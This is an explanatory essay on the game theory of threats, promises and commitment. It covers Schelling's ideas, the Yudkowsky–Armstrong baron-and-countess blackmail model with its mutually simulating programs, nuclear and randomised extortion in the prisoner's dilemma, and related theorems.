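# Blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma: One Formal Model for Threats and Cooperation

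## Threats, promises and the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Economists and philosophers use it to model how hard it is for self-interested agents to cooperate for their common good. In blackmail, one person demands something from another and threatens harm if the other refuses. In the theory of rational choice, both subjects depend on whether a player can commit to an act that he will later have reason to avoid. Several formal models that explain why rational players can cooperate in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma also imply that a rational player can fall victim to blackmail, or must carry out ruinous threats. In 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong discussed such a model, in which a baron blackmails a countess. The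 model is built from ideas in the game theory of the 1950s.

### The game

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this structure a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

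Game theorists write such a situation as a payoff matrix. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. An action strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation for Row. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. If both players follow their dominant action, they get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

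Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If one player alone switches from mutual defection to cooperation, that player's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

The payoff numbers stand for everything a player cares about, which need not be money or years in prison. Yudkowsky, in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), complained that the prison story hides this, since most readers feel some sympathy for the accomplice and do not really prefer betraying a loyal partner. If a player would rather not betray a loyal partner, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But altruists can still face the same payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*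 gives the example of two saints who want nothing for themselves but wish to feed the children of different cities.

Letting the players talk beforehand does not help either, because each still does better by defecting, whether or not they expect the other to keep an agreement. Game theorists call promises that nobody can enforce "cheap talk".

### Threats and promises as conditionals

A promise and a threat are both conditional statements about the speaker's own future conduct. Someone who promises says, "If you do what I ask, I will do something that benefits you." Someone who threatens says, "If you do not do what I ask, I will do something that harms you." In both cases the act would cost the speaker something. As working definitions, a promise is a commitment to benefit the other party at a cost to oneself if the other complies, and a threat is a commitment to harm the other party at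 a cost to oneself if the other does not. (Philosophers disagree about where threats end and offers begin.)

A threat differs from a warning in that the speaker would rather not carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used "warning" for an announcement of something the speaker would want to do anyway. In his example, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat.

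Someone who makes a promise has to keep it if it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Schelling concluded that promising more than necessary wastes the excess, whereas a person loses nothing by threatening more than necessary, so long as the other party gives in.

One of Schelling's games shows how much the risk of failure matters. If we read it as blackmail, the target pays or refuses, and the blackmailer then keeps her secret or reveals it. If he keeps it, the payoffs, with his listed first, are (1, 0) when she pays and (0, 1) when she refuses. If he reveals it after she has paid, they are (0, 0). If he reveals it after she refuses, both lose. Schelling didn't specify how much, so suppose each loses 4, which gives (−4, −4).

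A target who is sure that refusal means exposure will pay, because paying gives her 0 and exposure gives her −4. But the blackmailer may have misjudged her, or his message may not have reached her. If she refuses regardless with probability P, his expected payoff from a firm threat is (1 − P) − 4P, which is positive only when P is below one in five. He can do better by committing to a lottery that exposes her with a probability of one in four if she refuses. Her expected payoff from refusing is then ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 4 = −¼, still worse than paying, and his expected loss after a refusal falls from 4 to 1. The threat is now worth making as long as P is below one half.

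### Why nobody should believe either

These calculations assume that the blackmailer will do what he has announced. But once the target has refused, he gets 0 by keeping quiet and −4 by exposing her. Carrying out the threat cannot make her pay, because she has already chosen.

A promise fails in the same way. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma move in turn, and the second mover has promised to answer cooperation with cooperation. Once the first mover has cooperated, the second mover gets 3 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it.

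Game theorists formalize this reasoning as backward induction. They begin at the last choice in a game, work out what a player there would do, and use that to work out the choice before it. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover defects in either case, getting 5 instead of 3 if the first mover cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the first mover defected. The first mover therefore gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so defects. David Hume described the pattern in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests.

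Blackmail fails by the same reasoning. If the target refused, the blackmailer would keep quiet, so the target gets 0 from paying and 1 from refusing. She therefore refuses.

Without backward induction, the blackmailer's threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium, but a promise to return cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma cannot. In the blackmail game, "pay" and "reveal if she refuses" form an equilibrium. Refusing would lower the target's payoff from 0 to −4, and the blackmailer gains nothing by dropping a threat he does not have to carry out when she pays. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover can plan to always cooperate, always defect, copy the first mover, or do the opposite. Copying would reward cooperation and punish defection, but once the first mover cooperates, the second mover has to keep his promise at a loss, since always defecting would raise his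 payoff from 3 to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma therefore finds only one equilibrium, in which both players defect.

The empty threat survives in the matrix because, as Osborne's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* explains, each player is assumed to choose a plan once and for all and cannot change it as events unfold. To do without that assumption, game theorists look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans remain best responses from every choice point onward, including those that play never reaches. Backward induction finds this equilibrium in games like these two, and it eliminates both the blackmailer's threat and the cooperator's promise.

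### Binding oneself

Schelling answered that a player can gain by giving up the freedom to choose when the moment comes. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory (not the book itself). He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it at work.

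Schelling's simplest example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing that limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

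The house buyer binds himself to one action, but a player who makes a threat or promise has to fix a response to each action the other player might take. A rule that does this is called a tactic. A player is committed to a tactic when he is bound to follow it, in a way the other player can know, even if following it will be worse for him. A large enough penalty for breaking the tactic can bind him. If the blackmailer would lose more than 4 by keeping quiet after a refusal, he prefers to expose the target. If the second mover in the prisoner's dilemma would lose more than 2 by defecting against a cooperator, he prefers to keep his promise. Neither player incurs the penalty, because each prefers to follow his tactic.

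The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory gives an example of a threat and an example of a promise. In the first, a landowner threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant beside a neighbour who will not sell him her land. The plant would damage his own property too, so she should ignore him. He then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, which he can escape only if he is able to double the size of his lot, and she now has reason to sell. In the second, two poachers want to hunt an antelope. One drives the animal towards his partner, who shoots it, loads it onto a truck and could leave with everything. The first poacher fits the truck with an alarm and keeps the code to himself, which makes his partner's promise to share believable. The contract leaves the neighbour worse off, but the alarm benefits even the partner it constrains, because without it the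 two could not agree to hunt.

A threat can make a promise credible. Schelling considers a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise convincing. If he has ever done something he could be blackmailed for, he can confess it to the kidnapper. Otherwise, he can commit such an act in the kidnapper's presence. The kidnapper can then rely on the promise because he can blackmail the prisoner.

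Targets can commit themselves too. If the target visibly commits to refusing before the blackmailer commits himself, his threat can only bring about the loss that both want to avoid, so he has reason not to make it. Once he has committed, stubbornness doesn't help her. If each commits before learning that the other has, they end at (−4, −4).

### One form in two games

A player who says "I cooperate if and only if you do" or "I reveal your secret unless you pay" is announcing a tactic. Suppose the speaker moves second in each game and the other player knows the speaker is bound to the tactic. The table gives the speaker's payoff first.

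| | "I cooperate if and only if you do" | "I reveal your secret unless you pay" |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome without the commitment** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Outcome with the commitment** | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Where following it costs the speaker** | After the other complies: 3 instead of 5 | After the other refuses: −4 instead of 0 |

Each commitment raises the speaker's payoff by changing what the other player can expect from his or her own choice. The first mover's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 1 to 3, but the blackmail target's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Both commitments satisfy any theory that requires only that a commitment benefit the player who makes it, given the other's best response.

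Whether a conditional commitment is a promise, a threat or both depends on the payoffs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the speaker would defect against a defector anyway, so that half of "I cooperate if and only if you do" is only a warning. If the speaker's payoff from mutual defection is lowered from 1 to −1, defecting against a defector becomes worse for the speaker than cooperating, which would bring 0. The same sentence then contains a threat as well as a promise. In 1956, a year before the name "prisoner's dilemma" appeared in print, Schelling made a change of this kind to a game with the same structure and found that the player had to threaten and promise in one conditional commitment. By 1960 Schelling thought it best to treat threats and promises as "different aspects of the same tactic".

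In the original prisoner's dilemma both players choose at once, so a conditional commitment has to depend on something a player can know beforehand, such as the other's intentions or character. This brings back the problem of credibility, because a player may still profit from abandoning an intention that the other player can see.

Taking away the means of commitment would stop the blackmailer, but it would also prevent deals that both sides want. Schelling illustrates this with the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted has nothing to fear from someone who wants to coerce him, but for the same reason he cannot sell his vote. Likewise, players who cannot bind themselves are safe from blackmail but unable to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The open question is whether a theory of rational choice can let "I cooperate if and only if you do" succeed without also allowing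 "I reveal your secret unless you pay" to succeed.

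## The baron and the countess: a model of blackmail

Eliezer Yudkowsky's model of blackmail describes a threat that works on a victim who reasons correctly about her own interests. He presented it at a workshop of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organization he co-founded. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong then wrote it up for the online forum Less Wrong as *The Blackmail Equation* (2010).

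In Armstrong's story, the Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. She can pay him or refuse, and he can reveal the affair or stay silent. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility. If she pays, 10 units pass from her to him. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
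| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Without commitment, the baron would stay silent, because silence is worth 100 more to him than revelation whether or not the countess pays. She would keep her money, because paying costs her 10 whatever he does. The result is (0, 0), the game's only Nash equilibrium. The players in the prisoner's dilemma also have dominant actions, but both would prefer another outcome to the one those actions produce. In the blackmail game, no outcome is better than (0, 0) for both players, and the baron can gain only what the countess loses.

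Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, had used a matrix with the same choices in a 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). Ellsberg's victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably (as Armstrong's baron does), put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure of what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational.

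### Four tactics

The baron can respond in two ways to each of the countess's two actions, which gives him four tactics. For each tactic, the countess compares her payoff from paying with her payoff from refusing.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her payoff from paying | Her payoff from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-blackmail** | Reveal | Stay silent | −110 | 0 | She refuses: 0, 0 |
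| **Blabbermouth** | Reveal | Reveal | −110 | −100 | She refuses: −100, −100 |
| **Not-a-word** | Stay silent | Stay silent | −10 | 0 | She refuses: 0, 0 |
| **Blackmail** | Stay silent | Reveal | −10 | −100 | She pays: 10, −10 |

The countess has a reason to pay only under blackmail. If the baron always reveals or always stays silent, paying changes nothing, and under anti-blackmail he reveals only if she pays. The baron gets 10 from blackmail, 0 from silence or anti-blackmail, and −100 from always revealing, so he commits to blackmail and the countess pays.

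The same argument holds for any demand below 100 units. The countess would pay *d* units whenever she preferred −*d* to −100. Armstrong fixes the demand at 10, but a baron who could choose it would ask for almost 100, which is what his silence is worth to her.

### Two programs that model each other

To fill in the table, the baron has to predict the countess's reply to each tactic. Because each one's choice depends on what they expect the other to do, each seems to need a model of the other's model of them, and so on without end.

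The baron escapes the regress by supposing, whenever he considers a tactic, that the countess already believes he has adopted it. When he wonders what would happen if he were an anti-blackmailer, he imagines a countess who knows he is one and so only has to compare −110 with 0.

Armstrong admitted in the comments that he had a "sloppy understanding" of exactly when the argument applied, and added two short programs to make it precise. The program Baron takes the countess's source code as its input and runs as follows.

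1. Set the baron's utilities at 10 for a payment and −100 for a revelation.
2. Inspect the countess's source code, and continue only if she would accept the baron's behaviour as a fixed fact.
3. List the four tactics.
4. For each tactic, run Countess with that tactic as a known fact, and work out the baron's utility from her reply.
5. Choose the tactic with the highest utility.

The program Countess takes two inputs, a fact about the world called X and the baron's source code.

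1. If X implies what the baron's tactic is, accept that tactic as fixed.
2. If X does not, run Baron on the countess's own source code, stop as soon as it yields a tactic, and accept that tactic as fixed.
3. Set the countess's utilities at −10 for a payment and −100 for a revelation.
4. List her two options, to pay and not to pay.
5. Work out her utility from each option under the baron's tactic, and choose the better one.

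Suppose the countess starts without knowing the baron's tactic. She runs Baron, which tries anti-blackmail first and calls a new copy of Countess to find her reply. This copy already has anti-blackmail as X, so it skips the instruction to run Baron. It compares −110 with 0 and returns "not pay", which is worth 0 to the baron. Three more copies of Countess handle the other tactics in the same way. Baron then returns "blackmail", and the original countess compares −10 with −100 and pays.

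Countess calls Baron, and Baron calls a copy of Countess with a tactic filled in for X. That copy returns an answer without calling another program, so the calls stop there. If Baron left X blank, each copy of Countess would have to run Baron again, and neither program would ever finish.

The programs predict each other correctly. The countess learns the baron's tactic by running his code, and Armstrong notes that the baron can then run hers to confirm that he modelled her correctly. Armstrong also acknowledges that the programs are incomplete. Baron has no instruction for a countess who fails the test in its second step, and Armstrong does not specify how Baron would perform that test. Against other kinds of opponent, the programs may do badly or run forever.

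### The superior epistemic vantage

Armstrong lists six conditions for the result. The players must exchange source code, and both must be rational. The countess can choose only whether to pay, while the baron can choose a tactic that depends on what she does. He must model her as treating his decision as a fact she cannot influence, and she must in fact treat it that way. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage".

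The blackmail depends mainly on the countess taking the baron's tactic as fixed. The same payoffs produce no blackmail if she instead chooses a rule for whether to pay after each of his actions, and he takes her rule as fixed. Silence is then his best reply to every rule. Even if she paid only when he revealed the affair, he would get −90 by revealing it and 0 by staying silent. Since he will stay silent in any case, she chooses a rule under which she does not pay for silence, and the outcome is (0, 0).

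One commenter objected to the word "epistemic". The countess in the programs ends up knowing the baron's tactic as surely as he knows her reply, so she does not lose for lack of information. She loses because his program uses information about her to set the choice she faces, while her program uses information about him only to pick the better of her two actions.

The baron chooses before the countess but acts after her. The computer scientists Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer had generalized this arrangement in *Commitment and Extortion* (2007), three years before Armstrong's post. In their model, players make conditional commitments in a set order and then act in the reverse order. Each player can make his action depend on the actions of those who commit after him, but not on the commitments of those before him. In a two-player game with two actions each, the player who commits first has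 four conditional commitments and the other has two, as with the baron and the countess. Harrenstein and his co-authors proved that, in any two-player game of this kind, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second. But they assumed the order of commitment and did not try to explain how one player comes to commit before another.

They fixed the order because conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose one player commits to playing top if the other plays left, and bottom if the other plays right. The other commits to playing right if the first plays top, and left if the first plays bottom. No pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

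Armstrong similarly concludes that two players cannot each hold the vantage over the other. The baron might say, "I'll tell if you don't send the money, or if you try to stop me from blackmailing you." The countess might say, "I'll never send the money if you blackmail me." Each is making a decision depend on the other's tactic, so neither treats the other's tactic as fixed, and each would be wrong to assume that the other does.

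In a footnote, Armstrong calls this argument "a lie" because it leaves out tedious details. For example, the countess may speculate about what else the baron could do, and she may have a dozen other options. The result still holds as long as both players know that the speculation will never affect her decision and that she cannot use the extra options.

### Why the cost of the threat drops out

The baron loses 100 if he reveals the affair, but this loss does not affect his decision to threaten. Suppose he lost *K* instead of 100 by revealing it after a refusal. The blackmail tactic would still bring him 10, because the countess would pay and he would never reveal anything. *K* would appear only in his payoff from blabbermouth, which he would not choose. Armstrong makes the point by having the baron also threaten to burn down his own palace and kill his dogs. These additions do not lower his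 payoff as long as they do not weaken his commitment.

Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure with the same feature for finding the best conditional commitment in a two-player game. The player who commits first picks the outcome he likes best. For every action by the other player that would lead away from that outcome, he selects the response that hurts the other player most. He commits to these responses if they are enough to deter the other player from those actions, and otherwise tries his next-best outcome.

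The baron's favourite outcome is (10, −10), in which the countess pays and he stays silent. She can deviate only by refusing, and his most harmful response is to reveal her secret, which leaves her with −100. This is worse for her than −10, so the procedure stops at its first attempt and returns the blackmail tactic. It never checks how much a punishment would reduce the payoff of the player who carries it out.

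All of this assumes that the countess is certain to comply. If she might refuse with probability *p*, the baron's expected payoff from blackmail is 10(1 − *p*) − *Kp*, which is positive only when *p* is below 10/(10 + *K*). This threshold falls as *K*, his cost of carrying out the threat, rises. With Armstrong's cost of 100, he can tolerate a chance of refusal of just under one in eleven; with a cost of 10,000, only about one in a thousand.

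In the programs this certainty comes from the source code, because Baron can run Countess and see that she pays. Another commenter complained that Armstrong had thereby "assumed away almost all of the difficult parts of the problem", since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to an act one would clearly rather not perform. Ellsberg had ended his lecture with a similar doubt, concluding that successful blackmail is an art beyond the scope of logic because payoffs and risks have to be estimated subjectively.

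### The archduke and the predictor

Armstrong adds that the countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, can protect her if he has a superior epistemic vantage over the baron. The archduke announces that he will shoot the baron for adopting blackmail or blabbermouth, but not for adopting anti-blackmail or not-a-word. If being shot lowers the baron's payoff by 1,000, blackmail now brings him −990 and blabbermouth −1,100. He chooses one of the two tactics that still bring him 0, and the countess keeps her money. The archduke never has to fire, so he too can ignore the disutility of shooting a baron.

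In Armstrong's model, the archduke has to punish the baron for adopting the blackmail tactic if he wants to protect the countess. A commenter suggested that the archduke does not need the vantage, because he could make revelation unacceptable to the baron and let both lovers know it, so that the countess would no longer expect the baron to reveal the affair. But if the archduke shoots the baron only for revealing the affair, the countess still takes the baron's tactic as fixed and pays, and the baron gets 10 without revealing anything. Harrenstein and colleagues describe commitments that, like punishing the baron for his tactic, depend on other players' commitments and not only on their actions. In one of their three-player games, a player can use such commitments to secure an outcome that he could not secure by responding to actions alone.

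Armstrong compares the baron with the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the philosophers Spencer and Wells discuss in *Why Take Both Boxes?* In this problem, a person takes either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding a small sum. A predictor she knows to be uncannily good has put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

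Armstrong calls the predictor Omega and sets the large sum at a million pounds. Like the baron, Omega follows a conditional tactic, giving a million for taking one box and nothing for taking two. The person choosing cannot reply with a tactic of her own, such as taking both boxes if Omega follows this rule and one box if it does not. She has to accept the rule as a fact and pick an action, as the countess does, but unlike the countess she can become a million pounds richer. The player with the superior vantage controls the other player's options, and he can use that control to reward her as well as to extort money from her.

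### Yudkowsky's objections

In the first version of his post, Armstrong claimed that the countess could not escape. He argued that if she tried to make her choice depend on the baron's tactic, each would have to model the other's response to their own response, in an endless loop. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the workshop had reached no such conclusion, and that the model shows only that "a Countess designed a particular way can be blackmailed". The baron wins if he holds the superior vantage, but nothing guarantees that he will.

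Yudkowsky added that the countess does not need to outreason the baron either, because she can decide not to pay, whatever he does. She does not really need to worry if his program then runs forever. A baron who compared his four tactics against such a countess would find that blackmail and blabbermouth each give him −100 and the other two each give him 0, so he would have no reason to threaten her.

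As in Schelling's game, a firm refusal does not help her if the baron has already bound himself. One commenter therefore proposed that she should refuse any blackmailer whom a firm refusal would have deterred and pay the rest. The commenter added an exception for blackmailers who had made themselves impossible to deter in order to exploit this rule, whom she should also refuse. (Others argued about which player would manage to commit first.)

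The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says it is standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better, and he gives blackmail as an example. On that view, the countess who refuses to pay is irrational but better off. Yudkowsky was looking for a theory under which refusing is rational. He wrote that the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats".

Armstrong accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that he had listed conditions under which the countess is open to blackmail, and had not proved that every countess is. He withdrew the argument about infinite loops, which he said held only for "certain naive algorithms", and replaced it with the claim that two players cannot both hold the superior vantage. But he maintained that a countess who really treats the baron's tactic as fixed cannot later stop, because if she could, she would not have been treating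 it as fixed.

Armstrong also removed a faulty inference from the first version, where he had argued that because a rational baron believes the countess treats his tactic as fixed, she must treat it that way. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For related reasons, a program that reasons by formal proof cannot in general assume that whatever it or a similar program proves is true. Armstrong therefore deleted every step of the form "he is rational and believes X, hence X is true". He credited the whole method to Yudkowsky in a sequel, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2010), which applies it to the prisoner's dilemma. In the comments there, he apologized for overusing the word "rational".

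The rule for responding to offers but not to threats remained unfinished. When a commenter remarked that a countess who pays must have a defective decision algorithm, Armstrong answered that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably made this distinction, so "defective" would describe every algorithm anyone could then design. The commenter replied that one does exist for the simple case in which rational players know everything about each other, which is to respond to offers and ignore threats because that works best. He conceded that extending the rule to players who are uncertain about each other was probably too hard for him. In a later Less Wrong discussion of the post *An argument against indirect normativity*, Yudkowsky recalled being the first to write down an equation for the problem, and added that nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail.

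## The same model applied to the prisoner's dilemma

In March 2010 Armstrong followed his post on blackmail with a sequel in which the baron and the countess play the prisoner's dilemma. As before, the baron chooses a tactic, and the countess treats it as fixed and picks her best action. This time both gain, because the baron's best tactic leads them to cooperate. But when Armstrong gives each player a nuclear bomb, the same reasoning leaves the countess with nothing.

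### The copying tactic

The baron has two possible replies to each of the countess's two actions, so he again has four tactics. Armstrong calls them contrarian, trusting soul, bastard and copycat.

| Baron's tactic | If she cooperates | If she defects | Her payoff from cooperating | Her payoff from defecting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrarian** | Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 5 | She defects: 0, 5 |
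| **Trusting soul** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 | She defects: 0, 5 |
| **Bastard** | Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 | She defects: 1, 1 |
| **Copycat** | Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 1 | She cooperates: 3, 3 |

The baron gets 3 from copycat and at most 1 from any other tactic, so he commits to copycat. The countess then cooperates because 3 is better than 1, just as she paid in the blackmail game because −10 was better than −100.

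Like any promise, copying works only if the baron is bound to it, so he must be able to commit to a conditional tactic. If he could commit only to a single action, the countess would defect whichever one he chose, so he would commit to defecting and get 1. In the blackmail game, the same limit would lead him to commit to silence and get 0. With this limit, both are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) defines a reverse or inverse Stackelberg game as one in which the leader can announce a policy that depends on the follower's response. Cooperation and blackmail both depend on this extra power, which raises the baron's payoff from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0 to 10 in the blackmail game.

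### Adding a bomb

Armstrong's second game is a nuclear prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a third action, setting off a bomb, which is disastrous for both players whatever the other one does. Armstrong set the payoff for the bomb at minus infinity. A later version by Yudkowsky uses −100 for each player, which is easier to calculate with.

| | Countess cooperates | Countess defects | Countess nukes |
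|---|---|---|---|
| **Baron cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron nukes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

The baron now has three possible replies to each of three actions, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tactics. Armstrong wrote that there were nine. Nine is the number of cells in the matrix, and it is also the number of tactics that differ in their payoffs, because the baron's reply makes no difference once the countess has set off her own bomb. (One commenter suggested a variant called "please nuke me", in which the baron answers her bomb by cooperating. Another pointed out that its payoffs were the same as before.)

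The baron therefore only has to compare his replies to cooperation and defection. Each cell of the next table gives the result when the countess makes her best response to that pair of replies.

| | He cooperates if she defects | He defects if she defects | He nukes if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates if she cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **He defects if she cooperates** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
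| **He nukes if she cooperates** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |

The baron's best tactic is to defect if the countess cooperates and otherwise to nuke, which Armstrong calls nuclear blackmail. She gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so she cooperates, knowing that he will defect, and the result is (5, 0). No outcome in the game gives the baron more than 5, so no other tactic can improve his result.

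A much less destructive bomb would also work. Any punishment for defecting that left the countess below 0 would make her cooperate with a baron who was going to defect. He cannot inflict such a punishment in the plain dilemma, because she gets at least 1 whenever she defects.

Copying is a promise combined with a warning, because the baron gives up a better payoff only when the countess has cooperated. Nuclear blackmail is a threat with no promise. If she cooperates, he defects, as he would anyway, but if she refuses, he sets off the bomb and gets −100 instead of 1.

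Armstrong's model treats the two alike because it assumes the baron can bind himself to either. The commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* who complained that Armstrong had assumed away the difficulty of commitment thought the problem was even worse in the post about bombs. The infinite payoff makes it worse still, because if there were any chance that the countess would refuse, the baron's expected payoff from the threat would be minus infinity.

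### What the countess can guarantee

A theorem about inverse Stackelberg games explains why the baron gets 10 in one game, 3 in another and 5 in the third. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, starts from the payoff that the follower can guarantee herself. For each of her actions, we find what she would get if the leader gave the reply that hurt her most. Her guarantee is the highest of these payoffs. If *u*(*b*, *a*) is the countess's payoff when the baron does *b* and she does *a*, then her guarantee is

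*V* = max over *a* of (min over *b* of *u*(*b*, *a*)).

Averboukh proved that the leader can bring about exactly the outcomes that give the follower at least *V*. The leader therefore gets whichever of these is best for him.

The proof has two parts. First, no tactic can push the countess below *V*, because she can always take the action that guarantees it. Second, the baron can bring about any outcome that gives her *V* or more. He commits to playing his part in it if she plays hers, and to giving the most harmful reply if she does anything else. Deviating would give her at most *V*, so she has no reason to do it. (When she is indifferent, Averboukh assumes that she does what the baron prefers.) Harrenstein and his co-authors used the same kind of punishment in their procedure for finding the best commitment, and the theorem identifies the outcome at which that procedure stops in these games.

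| Game | What she can guarantee | Baron's best outcome that gives her at least this |
|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail** | −100 | 10, −10 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Nuclear prisoner's dilemma** | −100 | 5, 0 |

In the blackmail game, the baron can reduce the countess to −110 if she pays and to −100 if she refuses, so she can guarantee herself −100. If she pays and he stays silent, she loses only 10, so he can demand the payment. In the plain dilemma, he can reduce her to 0 if she cooperates but only to 1 if she defects, so she can guarantee herself 1. This rules out (5, 0), and the baron's best remaining outcome is (3, 3). The bomb lowers her guarantee to −100, so he can demand (5, 0).

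The baron in this model has no preference for mutual benefit. He cooperates in the plain dilemma because he cannot hurt a defector badly enough to get anything better. When he gains a way to do that, he stops cooperating, although (3, 3) is still available.

### Extortion without a bomb

Armstrong concluded that the bombs let the baron force his preferred outcome, whereas without them he could only force cooperation. But even in the plain dilemma, the baron can do better than (3, 3) if he is allowed to randomise.

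Suppose he always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with defection with probability *p*. The countess gets 1 by defecting. If she cooperates, her expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*), because she gets 3 when he cooperates and 0 when he defects. She therefore cooperates as long as

3(1 − *p*) > 1,

or as long as *p* is below ⅔. The baron's expected payoff is then

3(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 3 + 2*p*,

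which rises with *p*. If he sets *p* at 0.6, he gets 4.2 and she gets 1.2. As *p* approaches ⅔, his payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and hers falls towards 1.

Averboukh's theorem gives the same limit. The baron can randomise between the outcomes (3, 3) and (5, 0), giving the second as much probability as her guarantee of 1 allows. Compared with mutual defection, copying would raise each player's payoff by 2, while randomised extortion raises his by almost 10/3 and hers by almost nothing. Extortion also lowers their combined payoff, which is 6 when both cooperate but only 5 when he defects alone.

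For this to work, the countess must know the probability but not the outcome of the random choice. If she could foresee that the baron was going to defect, she would defect too, and both would get 1. His expected payoff would then be 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*, so he would do best to set *p* to zero and copy her. The baron can therefore extort her in this way if he has a private source of randomness, but not if his program reveals everything he will do.

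Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, found that such extortion can eliminate cooperation. In their example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and Bob sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. If she refuses to lend, neither gains or loses anything. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot beforehand and learn how likely it is to cooperate, but not whether it will this time.

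If Bob's robot always cooperates, he has reason to make it a little less reliable, because Alice would still lend to one that cooperated 99% of the time. He can keep lowering the rate until her expected profit from the loan is zero. If the robot cooperates with probability *q*, that profit in thousands of dollars is 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* is ⅚, or about 83%. At that rate Alice cannot recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate. Without a simulation she has no reason to trust the robot, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend.

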